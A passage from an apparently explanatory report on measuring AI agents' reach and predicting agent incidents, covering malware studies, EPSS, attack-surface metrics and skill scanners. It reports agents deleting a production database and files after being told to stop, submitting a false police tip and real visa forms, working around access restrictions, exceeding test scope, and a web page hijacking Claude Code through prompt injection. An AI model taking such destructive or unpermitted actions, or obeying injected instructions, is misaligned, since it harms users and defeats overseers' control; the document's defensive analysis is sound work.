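These probabilities went into a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The static version took the call sequences from each app's code. The runtime version took them from app runs driven either by Monkey, a program that generated random input for five minutes per app, or by about 5,000 paid testers. The combined version merged the static and runtime sequences.

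The researchers started with 2,723 benign and 2,694 malicious apps. In the table, precision is the share of flagged apps that were malicious, recall is the share of malicious apps that the classifier flagged, and the F-measure is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Evidence | F-measure, families | F-measure, packages | Precision, packages | Recall, packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
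| Runtime, paid testers | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Runtime, Monkey | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Static and paid testers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Static and Monkey | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Onwuzurike and colleagues conclude that static analysis is at least as effective as runtime analysis, depending on how the apps are operated, and that combining them works best. But the differences are small, and two are in the opposite direction. With packages, Monkey's runs alone scored slightly higher than static analysis, and adding the testers' runs to the static evidence slightly lowered the score.

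The rows also cover different apps, because some apps failed to run and others were too large to analyse. A fairer comparison uses only the apps that all three versions classified, about 3,900 in each case. Adding up the false alarms and missed malware that the paper reports for these apps, with packages, gives:

| Source of the runs | Errors, static | Errors, runtime | Errors, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
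| Monkey | 366 | 310 | 263 |
| Paid testers | 363 | 468 | 362 |

When Monkey ran the apps, combining static and runtime evidence produced 28% fewer errors than static analysis alone, a clearer benefit than the F-measures show. Combining them made no difference when paid testers ran the apps, probably because the testers triggered an average of only 14% of an app's own calls, compared with 20% for Monkey. Runs that trigger more calls could therefore change which method performs better.

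These results apply to agents mainly when screening a skill or server for malice. Detecting malware means recognising a property that a program already has, whereas an accident may never happen, even to an agent with every known weakness. At PocketOS, the editor, the model and the cloud service were all legitimate products, so a perfect malware detector would not have flagged any of them.

Accidents are also much rarer than malware was in this sample, where it made up about 43% of the apps. The combined Monkey version wrongly flagged about 6% of benign apps and caught about 93% of malicious ones. If only one app in a hundred were malicious, 13% of its warnings would be correct at the same error rates. If a method for predicting agent accidents had similar error rates, most of its warnings would be false alarms.

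### Severity scores and exploitation forecasts

Security teams face a similar forecasting problem with software flaws. They learn of far more flaws than they can fix, and attackers exploit only a small share. Many teams decide which flaws to fix first using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead uses a model fitted to records of past exploitation to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

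EPSS began with 16 variables that fitted in a spreadsheet. In a 2019 presentation of that early work, Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, found that attackers had exploited 5.5% of known flaws. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 7 would have covered 45% to 65% of the exploited ones, but only 5% to 7% of the fixes would have gone to exploited flaws. The current fourth version dates from March 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares it with CVSS across about 239,000 flaws:

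| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of fixes that went to flaws exploited within 30 days | Share of exploited flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS, at a similar share of exploited flaws fixed | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

Fixing a random half of the flaws would have covered about half of the exploited ones. The CVSS rule therefore did about 1.5 times as well as chance, and EPSS about twelve times. One of EPSS's creators wrote the comparison and runs a company that sells support for EPSS, but the gap is far too large to come from small choices in the analysis.

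EPSS has an advantage because its developers chose its weights by checking them against later exploitation. It uses facts about the flaw itself, such as the type of programming error, together with mentions on websites and signs of attacks around the world. It does not need a record of the system that a team is trying to protect, so its advantage does not show that runtime observation is better than static analysis. An exposure measure based entirely on permissions could choose its weights the same way.

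CVSS and EPSS also measure different things. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that CVSS's own documentation describes CVSS as a measure of severity, not risk. In the expected-harm sum, EPSS estimates part of p and CVSS addresses part of s. A team that used only EPSS could fix a trivial flaw that is likely to be exploited before one that is less likely to be exploited but would expose every customer's records.

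The kind of data that makes EPSS possible is not available for agents. Its developers collect evidence of exploitation for about 12,000 flaws a month, whereas the public record of agent incidents is small and uneven. Forecasts also become less accurate over time. The third version of EPSS lost a little accuracy over two years, and agents' models and tools can change in much less time.

### Agent incidents in 2025 and 2026

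Individual incidents can show whether the harmful action was within the agent's permissions and whether earlier records contained any warning, but they cannot be used to calculate a rate.

Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes a single request that erased a storage volume. The access token permitted the deletion, although nobody had asked for it. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The cloud provider kept the backups on the same volume, so they were erased too, and the newest copy the company could recover was three months old.

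A search for stored tokens could have revealed the danger, but the company's own records probably would not have, since it had made the token for other work. Outside records gave more warning. Crane lists earlier cases involving Cursor, including one from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files after its user told it to stop. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic model report, gives the model, Claude Opus 4.6, a destructive-action rate of 40% to 48% in coding tests with part of the interaction written in advance. Because the tests were artificial, the rate cannot predict behavior in ordinary work, but it is evidence of a tendency that no list of permissions would show.

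Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a group of incidents with little real-world impact. In one, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out an example task for each of several randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police form with an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions", so the action was within the agent's permissions. An analyst listing the browser's possible actions would have included "submit any public form", but might not have foreseen a false tip in a murder investigation.

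Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case from the same report in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. These appear to be the US visa applications identified in later coverage. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) states that the agents filed 20 incomplete applications after practice environments failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August. In this case, an earlier record contained the action three months before most of the applications, but it could have served as a warning only if someone had found it in time.

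In other cases from Anthropic's report, models worked around access restrictions on outside systems. Those actions were reachable but not permitted, so an audit of the agent's own permissions would not have listed them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more cases, from cybersecurity tests, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Someone who read only the test's description would have underestimated what the agents could reach, but checking the actual network settings could have revealed the connection before any test began.

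The UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access in its own test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. At that rate, ten trial runs would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such action. The Institute already knew that the model could use the internet, but the runs showed how often it would misuse that access under those conditions.

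An agent's permissions can matter to an attacker even when the agent does nothing. tianpan.co's *AI Agent Permission Creep* describes the August 2025 theft of access tokens from an integration between the chat service Drift and Salesforce, which stores companies' customer data. The tokens gave access to more than 700 customer environments, and their permissions determined how far the damage could spread. Someone who holds a stolen token can use it without going through the agent, so a record of the agent's good behaviour would not have protected those customers.

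When the attacker works through the agent, the agent's behaviour matters as well. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports a demonstration in which a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, when the user had only asked it to summarise a website.

### Why known incidents mislead

Counting how many harmful actions were within an agent's reach cannot show whether reach predicts harm. Every action that happened was reachable, so the count would be 100% whether or not reach distinguishes dangerous agents from safe ones. An analyst would have to compare the reach of agents that caused harm with the reach of agents that did not. If 70% of all agents have excessive access, and 70% of the agents in incidents do too, excessive access does not help predict which agents will have incidents.

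Known incidents are also an unusual sample, because some harms are easier to notice than others. A business owner notices a deleted database within minutes because it stops the business, but a leaked file may leave no visible sign. The police department's website had marked the false tip as spam, and Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, more than two months after its model sent it.

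The number of incidents found depends on who searches and how thoroughly. After OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases (Fortune, 2026). The search had missed some runs with internet access, including a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as severe. Few organisations that use agents could search on this scale, and many may not keep the transcripts.

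Companies also choose what to publish. Bot Mutiny cites a report that Google disclosed a May 2026 incident with its Gemini model only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's October report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate an incident rate from the examples. A company that searches for incidents and publishes them will also make its agents look more dangerous than those of a company that does neither.

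### The over-privilege survey

One survey appears to show directly that permissions predict incidents. Among organisations that gave AI systems more access than they needed, 76% reported a security incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to the task (Teleport, 2026). Teleport, which sells access control systems for computing infrastructure, commissioned the survey. In December 2025, Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 senior security and infrastructure leaders at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees.

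Teleport's figure of "4.5x more security incidents" for over-privileged systems compares the shares of organisations that had at least one incident (76% and 17%), not the number of incidents. Its overall incident rate of 59% also includes organisations that only strongly suspected an incident. The questions covered AI systems in general, so some of the answers may not concern agents.

Teleport's announcement does not give the sizes of the two groups, but the overall rate allows an estimate. If every respondent belonged to one group or the other, about 71% (roughly 146 organisations) had over-privileged systems and the other 59 did not. Chance alone would not produce such a large difference between groups of that size.

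The difference could still reflect how much each organisation uses AI. Organisations that use AI heavily tend to give it more access and also have more opportunities for something to go wrong. Teleport describes 92% of respondents as having "near-term AI initiatives" in production infrastructure, so some may have had little AI running yet. An organisation that had barely started using AI could report both tight access and no incidents.

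Suppose access had no effect, and 85% of heavy users and 10% of light users had incidents. The survey's result would then require 88% of the over-privileged organisations to be heavy users, compared with only 9% of the others. Heavy use is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the imbalance would have to be so large.

The order of events is a more serious problem. An organisation may discover that its AI had too much access only because an incident led it to investigate. Before the incident, the same respondent might have said that access was limited to what the task required. Respondents reported access and incidents in the same survey, and nobody checked their answers against actual permissions. Leaders who take security seriously may also look harder for incidents, which would bias the result in the opposite direction.

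Other answers from the survey show that such a comparison can mislead. Teleport's *From Zero Trust to Agent Trust* gives incident rates of 72% for organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% for those that were not. Confidence may lead to carelessness, but confident organisations may also use more AI. Organisations that relied heavily on static credentials, such as passwords and long-lived access keys, had an incident rate of 67%, compared with 47% for those with low reliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. The magazine quotes the survey report as calling access the "single most predictive factor", ahead of industry, maturity and confidence. The larger gap for access does not show that access causes incidents, because all these factors may be related to each other and to how much AI an organisation uses.

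The survey is therefore modest evidence that organisations with loose access have more incidents. It does not test static analysis, since nobody analysed any permissions, and it does not compare permissions with behaviour.

### Following agents forward

The surveys, incident reports and malware tests described here all start from past harm or existing labels. A prospective study would measure a large group of agents first and then record what happened to them. Researchers would prepare a static report and a runtime profile for each agent, turn both into scores by a fixed rule, and follow the agents for a year.

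The study would need a lot of agents because incidents are rare. To tell a rate of p₁ from a rate of p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

agents. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 1% and 2%, this comes to about 2,300 agents per group:

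| Incident rates | Agents per group | Expected incidents in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 60 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 65 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 69 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 70 |

As incidents become rarer, researchers need to observe many more agents, but the number of incidents they need hardly changes. To detect a doubling of the incident rate, they need 60 to 70 incidents, however long those take to collect. To detect a doubling separately for malicious components, attacks and mistakes, they would need about that many incidents of each kind.

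The formula also assumes that agents are independent, but agents at the same company often share credentials, tools and managers. If each company contributed 20 agents and the correlation between their outcomes were 0.05, the study would need almost twice as many agents, or about 4,500 per group. However, if over-privilege raised an organisation's incident rate from 17% to 76%, the gap reported in Teleport's survey, a study with about a dozen organisations in each group would probably detect it.

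Researchers would have to search every agent's records equally thoroughly, or the agents with the best logs would seem the most dangerous. Whoever decides whether an event counts as an incident should not know the agent's scores. Recording blocked attempts and near misses would provide more data, although these may have different causes from completed harm. Researchers should also record how much work each agent does, so that an agent does not seem more dangerous just because it has more chances to fail.

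Operators can also distort the comparison by acting on the scores. If an operator sees a high score and removes the dangerous permission, the agent may have no incidents, and the score will look wrong even though it may have prevented harm. Researchers could keep the scores private during the study, but they should still report urgent problems, such as a token that can erase a company's database. They could analyse those agents separately.

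Researchers could compare the measures with the approach Empirical Security used for software flaws. They would rank the same agents by the static score, the runtime score and a combination of both, then count how many of the year's incidents involved agents in each ranking's top tenth. Weighting each incident by the damage it caused would keep fifty misdirected emails from outweighing one lost database. If they fitted the combined score to one set of agents, they would have to test it on another.

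A ranking can predict incidents without showing how to prevent them. To find out whether excess access causes harm, researchers could randomly choose half of the over-privileged agents and remove the permissions their work does not require. Random choice would make the two halves similar in how heavily their owners use AI, how confident the owners are and how carefully they look for incidents. The survey did not control for these differences.

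Even a study with 4,600 agents would reveal almost nothing about the rarest disasters. If one agent in 100,000 caused a catastrophic loss each year, the expected number of such losses in the study would be about 0.05 a year. For harm that rare, an analyst would still have to rely on what the agent can reach, how much damage it could do there, and how well the barriers around it work.

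## Building an exposure measure that can compare agents

A company choosing between two agents, or a marketplace deciding which skills to review first, has to rank them by what they can reach and how much damage they could do there. Security engineers had the same problem with ordinary software, and the attack surface metric is one of their main solutions.

### The attack surface metric

Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 likely opportunities for attack, such as open network sockets. With Pincus and Wing, he then developed the idea and used it to compare versions of Windows. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) turned it into a systematic method, which Manadhata and Wing later presented in a journal article, *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011).

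The attack surface is the set of ways an attacker can enter a system and potentially cause damage. It has three parts: methods (pieces of the program) that take in or send out data, channels such as network sockets, and stored data that both the system and an attacker can use, such as files. Manadhata and colleagues consider a plain count of these misleading, because some help an attacker far more than others. They instead divide each item's damage potential by the effort needed to use it, and add up the ratios within each part:

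⟨Σ damage/effort for methods, Σ damage/effort for channels, Σ damage/effort for data⟩.

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, a channel's on its protocol, and a data item's on its type. The attacker's effort depends on the access rights they must first acquire. The analyst chooses a number for each level, and dividing damage potential by effort gives the contribution to the measure. For example, if administrator privileges count as 5, ordinary privileges as 3, access after a login as 3, and access open to anyone as 1, an administrator method behind a login contributes 5/3, or about 1.7, and an ordinary method open to anyone contributes 3.

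Manadhata and colleagues applied the metric to two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. They found the methods by analysing the source code, and the channels and data by monitoring the running program, so the metric already combined static analysis with runtime observation. They had no tool to trace data passed between methods, so their results understate the attack surfaces.

Manadhata and colleagues surveyed twenty expert system administrators and analysed two years of Microsoft security bulletins to validate their method. These tests address whether the method's steps are reasonable, but do not establish that systems with larger attack surfaces suffer more harm. The researchers intend the metric only for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers or two versions of one program.

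In ordinary software, each method can have its own access rights, so the effort an attacker needs can differ between methods. But an attacker who gets text into an agent's input, for instance by emailing the office assistant, can try to trigger any of its tools, so the effort is often about the same for all of them. Effort still helps distinguish one agent from another, since an agent that reads mail from strangers is easier to attack than one that reads only its owner's files.

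### Two formulas from 2026

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, leave out effort and measure the tools that the model can call at a given step. For a set V of visible tools, they define

AS(V) = the number of medium- and high-risk tools in V,

UE(V) = the number of those tools that still lack a required authorisation,

WAS(V) = Σ risk(t), summed over every tool t in V,

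where low risk counts 0, medium 1 and high 4. Tools that only read are low-risk, and tools that make reversible changes are medium-risk. A tool is high-risk if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or involve a transfer of value. An authorisation might be a confirmed recipient for an email.

Their benchmark has 100 tools for calendars, mail and files. With all of them visible, AS is 26 and WAS is 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools and three medium-risk ones. Iyer and Babu then compared several ways of hiding tools from the agent, using a simple program as the agent. It obeyed every planted instruction for which it had the tool:

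| Tools shown to the agent | Average AS per step | Average WAS per step | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 95.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 7.77 | 100% |
| Those that can run at this point | 1.51 | 4.74 | 75% |
| The next one the task needs | 0.20 | 0.45 | 25% |
| The next one the task needs, if authorised | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0% |

Keyword matching cut the count by 90% but stopped no attacks, because the attacker needs only one tool to be visible at the right moment. The last two rows have almost the same count but different results. UE separates them, at 0.11 per task for the first and zero for the second. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks and attacks themselves, so the percentages are weak evidence about real agents, but the table shows that a smaller total does not necessarily mean a safer agent.

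Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, measure a whole system. They list the places where an attacker could get in, such as a network port or the installation of a skill, and calculate

A = Σ Pᵢ × Iᵢ × γᵢ × λᵢ.

For each place i, P is the probability that an attack succeeds, I is the share of the system's resources and credentials that the attack opens up, γ is the gain in privilege, and λ reflects how long the weakness lasts. Each factor lies between 0 and 1. A weakness with values of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 would add their product, 0.02, to the total.

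The privilege factor is a flawed way to compare agents that start with different amounts of access. Jamshidi and colleagues define it as the ratio of privilege after the attack to privilege before it. If an attack adds two units of privilege, an agent that started with two units has a factor of 2, while one that started with 20 has a factor of 1.1. The agent that started with more access gets the smaller factor, even though an attacker who controls it can do more.

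The impact factor has a similar weakness because it is a share of resources, which gives a salary file the same weight as a lunch menu. Adding a thousand harmless files that the attacker cannot reach would lower the share and make the system look safer.

### Measured and judged inputs

All three methods combine facts that an analyst can observe with numbers that someone has to choose:

| Method | Measured or counted | Judged |
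|---|---|---|
| Attack surface metric | Methods, channels and data items | The numbers for privilege, protocol, data type and access rights |
| Iyer and Babu | Visible tools, and whether the required authorisation is present | Each tool's risk level, which authorisations it requires, and the weights 0, 1 and 4 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | How often test attacks succeed, and what they open up | The choice of attacks, the weights in the privilege formula, and how to scale each factor |

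Even a measured input depends on the test conditions. Jamshidi and colleagues found that attacks compromised a single agent in 24% of trials, but compromised a seven-agent system in 86% when it carried out any action that at least one agent proposed. The models were no weaker in the larger system, but the attacker had seven chances to succeed. If those chances were independent, the expected rate would be 1 − (1 − 0.24)⁷, or about 85%.

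Iyer and Babu had two people assign the risk levels and used the higher one when they disagreed. They say they chose a weight of 4 for high-risk steps because it is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step count for more than two medium ones, but 3 would also do that. With a weight of 3, the full set of tools would score 72 instead of 95.

### How splitting and merging tools changes a count

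Suppose the office assistant has separate tools for reading mail, saving a draft, sending mail and deleting mail. With Iyer and Babu's weights, the tools score 0, 1, 4 and 4, a total of 9. If the developer merges them into one tool called `manage_mail`, with an argument that selects the operation, the total falls to 4, even though the assistant can do exactly what it could before. Adding a second tool for sending mail would raise the total without giving the assistant any new ability.

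An analyst can avoid both effects by counting kinds of action instead of tools. Each kind counts once if the agent can bring it about by any route:

E = Σ w(k), summed over every kind of action k that the agent can reach.

The result then depends on how the list divides actions into kinds. A list that separates deleting mail from deleting files will give higher totals than one with a single entry for deletion. Using one fixed list for every agent makes the totals comparable, although the list's author decides which abilities count as one and which as several. Android and AWS have such lists because they enforce them, but analysts of agents have to agree on one. Stein's division of tools into those that read, those that analyse and those that change things is too coarse, since it puts saving a draft and transferring money in the same group.

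### Two agents, compared five ways

Consider two invented agents. Agent A answers customers' questions, and agent B maintains software. An analyst has given each tool a severity weight and recorded 10,000 calls from each agent:

| Agent | Tool | Weight | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read tickets | 1 | 6,000 |
| A | Search documents | 1 | 3,500 |
| A | Send email | 5 | 480 |
| A | Issue refunds | 8 | 20 |
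| B | Read files | 1 | 9,600 |
| B | Write files | 3 | 400 |
| B | Run a shell | 10 | 0 |

The agent that looks more exposed depends on the measure:

| Measure | A | B | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | 4 | 3 | A |
| Sum of tool weights | 15 | 14 | A |
| The same sum, with the shell replaced by three actions | 15 | 26 | B |
| Mean severity per call | 1.206 | 1.08 | A |
| Weight never exercised | 0 of 15 | 22 of 26 | B |

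The first reversal comes from describing the shell differently, although B itself has not changed. As a tool, the shell weighs 10, but it allows B to delete data (8), send data out (5) and read credentials (9), which together weigh 22. The original lead was only one point, so a weight of 12 for the shell would also have put B ahead. A shell can do more than these three things, and adding installing programs and changing settings would raise B's total again, so the analyst has to settle the list of actions before anyone scores the agents.

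A moves back ahead on mean severity because this measure weights each action by how often it occurs:

A: (6,000 × 1 + 3,500 × 1 + 480 × 5 + 20 × 8) / 10,000 = 1.206

B: (9,600 × 1 + 400 × 3) / 10,000 = 1.08

B never used its shell, so the shell adds nothing to its mean. Most of A's lead comes from its emails. Refunds are A's most severe actions, but they contribute only 0.016. If 180 of B's file reads had been deletions, its mean would only have equaled A's.

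A longer record would not solve this, because an average gives very little weight to rare events, however well an analyst has measured their frequency. By the 3/n rule, the three unused actions together have a rate of at most 0.03% in similar work. Even if all of them were credential reads, they would raise B's mean by only 0.0024.

The last reversal occurs because A has used every tool it has, and B has used none of its severe actions. B's record therefore has no examples of the actions that account for 22 of its 26 points. This may be a reason to remove the shell, since none of the recorded work needed it. But unexercised weight is a poor measure of danger by itself, because it would fall to zero if B deleted a file, read a password and sent it to a stranger.

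The ranking also depends on the unit. Suppose A's calls came from 2,000 tickets and B's from 200 programming jobs. Total severity is then about 6 per ticket for A and 54 per job for B, which reverses the ranking by call. B's jobs are longer, so each one gives it more chances to do something harmful. Severity per job is more useful than severity per call for a company deciding whether to hand over a certain amount of work.

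### Severity and reversibility

Adding up severity weights assumes that their proportions are meaningful, for example that reading five tickets is as serious as sending one email. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 10 seldom justify that assumption. Under Iyer and Babu's weights, A's four tools score 0, 0, 4 and 4. If writing a file counts as medium-risk, mean severity is 0.2 for A and 0.04 for B. Changing the weights has increased A's lead from 12% to a factor of five, although both agents' actions are the same.

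The same weights narrow the gap in reach. B's reach is now 9 and A's is 8, partly because reading credentials now counts as zero. Iyer and Babu's criteria put read-only tools in the lowest group, which is reasonable for calendars but not for passwords. Reading a password changes nothing at the time, but the harm comes later, when someone uses it.

Whether an action can be reversed depends on the deployment as well as the action, as the erased backups at PocketOS showed. A general list can classify deletion as severe unless the data can be recovered. For a particular agent, the analyst has to check the backups, find out whether payments can be cancelled, and record the answers separately from the general weight. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects a harmless action or a good backup.

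### When scanners rate the same skills

Different raters can also get different results from the same scale. In Cihon and colleagues' study of agent code, raters agreed least about actions. Automated scanners can disagree much more than human raters do.

Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions from the ClawHub marketplace:

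| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 (8%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 (7%) |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared abilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (49%) |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9% of those were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 468, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged were at most 10.4% of those that either flagged. Cohen's kappa, which is similar to Fleiss's kappa but compares two raters, was between 0.045 and 0.082, close to zero.

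Some of this disagreement reflects how readily each scanner flags a skill. Static analysis flagged so few skills that its overlap with SkillSpector could not have exceeded 13.5%, even if SkillSpector had flagged all of them too. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with 49% of all skills, so the two scanners agree more than the headline figures suggest.

Koc and colleagues emphasise that the scanners also look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the marketplace judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 7%. Among the 25,504 skills judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 13% and SkillSpector flagged 75%. The marketplace's verdicts come from a language model that had access to the scanners' results, so the verdicts are not an independent test of the scanners' accuracy.

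*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compares scanner results with human judgments of 180 ClawHub skills. Two people reviewed the skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements and settled which skills needed a closer look. Of the skills that did, the scanner based on a language model had flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers judged that 24% needed a closer look. These percentages are weighted to represent 276 skills whose files exactly matched an archived copy, so they may not hold for the whole marketplace.

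People can agree fairly well when they apply the same criteria to the same question. In *SkillConsist* (2026), two reviewers independently judged whether 633 skills did what they declared, and reached a kappa of 0.76. The scanners don't all test for the same thing, so *Context Matters* (2026) treats their results as alerts rather than labels.

SkillSpector raised 77% of the flags in Koc and colleagues' data, so an exposure score that added up flags would mostly reflect that one scanner. An analyst can use the scanners to find possible actions, but should record which scanner found each one and check the severe ones by hand.

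### How far to follow chains

The list of reachable actions also depends on how many steps the analyst follows. Dehghantanha proposes a measure called privilege-escalation distance. The analyst draws the system as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and finds the shortest path from any untrusted input u to any privileged action π:

PED = min distance(u, π).

For the office assistant, a stranger's message influences the model, and the model can send mail, so the distance to sending mail is two. Obtaining a payslip takes a third step, through the payroll mailbox. A longer distance is meant to indicate more barriers, but a program that only forwards the model's calls would add one to the distance without making an attack harder. The measure is more useful if the analyst also notes what could stop the attack at each step.

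Iyer and Babu acknowledge that rating tools one at a time misses dangers that arise from using them in sequence. An analyst who follows these sequences has to follow them equally far for each agent. An analyst who traces B's shell as far as stored credentials but stops at A's email tool will miss anything that other programs do when A emails them. One workable rule is to follow every sequence through the systems that the agent's owner controls, include any outside program known to act on the agent's messages, and state where the analysis stopped.

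### Workload and version

Agents A and B do different jobs, one in customer service and the other in programming, so differences between their records partly reflect the jobs. An analyst comparing two agents for the same job can test them on the same tasks, with the same files and accounts. If the agents have different jobs, the analyst can give both the same planted instructions and report the results separately from their ordinary work. In a review of 50 papers, Chen and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mainly measure whether attacks succeed and how much they disrupt the agent's work, with less coverage of over-privilege, which is access the agent doesn't need. An analyst would therefore need to add a check for over-privilege to most of them.

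Dehghantanha recommends that each report include the agent's version, the model's settings, the policies in force, the list of tools and any limits on how fast the agent can act. Reports should also describe the environment, because the same skill can have different capabilities on different hosts, as Xiong and Zhang point out. If B's shell ran in a sandbox with no credentials and no network, B could no longer read credentials or send data out, and its reach would fall from 26 to 12, below A's 15.

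Dehghantanha also recommends calculating confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the recorded trials and measuring how much the result varies. Bootstrapping fails for an action that never occurred in the trials, because the action can't appear in any of the new samples either. The interval then runs from zero to zero and appears to rule the action out. The 3/n rule still gives a usable upper limit.

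### A short reporting profile

These choices suggest a profile with four parts: the reachable actions by type, their observed rates with upper limits, the severe actions that have not occurred, and the conditions of measurement. The first three fit in one table. For the two agents, with 95% upper limits in brackets, it would be:

| Kind of action | Severity | Rate for A | Rate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
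| Read ordinary data | 1 | 95% (95.4%) | 96% (96.3%) |
| Write files | 3 | Not reachable | 4% (4.3%) |
| Send data out | 5 | 4.8% (5.2%) | None seen (0.03%) |
| Issue refunds | 8 | 0.2% (0.29%) | Not reachable |
| Delete data | 8 | Not reachable | None seen (0.03%) |
| Read credentials | 9 | Not reachable | None seen (0.03%) |

Agent A's two reading tools now share a row, so its total reach is 14 instead of 15. "Not reachable" and "none seen" have to stay separate because only "not reachable" is meant to rule an action out. The limits assume that calls are independent, and they would be wider if we counted tasks instead of calls.

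The three "none seen" entries are the severe actions that B has not taken. For each one, B's owner needs to decide whether to remove the access, explain what future work requires it, or test what B does when a task or an attacker gives it a reason to use that access.

The fourth part could be a few lines like these for B:

- **Version:** model, prompt, tools and skills as of 1 June, with no changes during the recording
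- **Work:** 200 programming jobs in May, with no planted attacks
- **Record:** tool calls and operating system events
- **Reach:** access rules and stored credentials checked, and chains followed through all company systems
- **Barriers and recovery:** no sandbox, daily backups under a separate account

A reader who sees that B's work included no planted attacks will know that the 0.03% limit does not apply to a hostile email. The reader can also tell when the profile is out of date, for instance because B has received a new model.

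### The case for and against a single score

A profile takes time to read, and Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June 2026. A marketplace that can review only a few hundred skills a month has to put them in some order, and a score does this consistently. If the marketplace published only profiles, each reviewer would have to weigh refunds against deletions privately, and perhaps differently every time. A published formula at least lets others check and criticise the weights. EPSS shows that a single number can be very useful for deciding what to fix first, once it has been fitted to enough real outcomes. The expected-harm sum would be the right single number for an agent if anyone knew the probabilities and losses.

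Nobody does this yet, so today's scores depend on weights that people choose, and the two-agent example shows how easily those choices can reverse a ranking. Owners also can't tell from a single number what they need to do. An agent that often sends mail to the wrong people and an agent with an unused permission to delete a database could have the same score, but the first needs a check on recipients and the second needs less access.

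Scores also change how developers behave. A developer judged by the number of tools could merge tools to lower the count, and one judged by mean severity could lower the mean by having the agent make thousands of harmless extra reads. Xiong and Zhang cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to argue against building downloads, stars and file counts into a lasting score. They also oppose combining metadata, code review, access rules and runtime evidence into one trust score, because each provides evidence about something different. Manadhata and colleagues kept methods, channels and data as three separate totals, and cite a 2001 workshop that concluded no single measure of security would succeed.

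Some comparisons need no weights at all. If agent X can take every action that agent Y can, its total reach is at least as large under any weights that are not negative:

if R(Y) ⊆ R(X), then Σ w(k) over R(Y) ≤ Σ w(k) over R(X).

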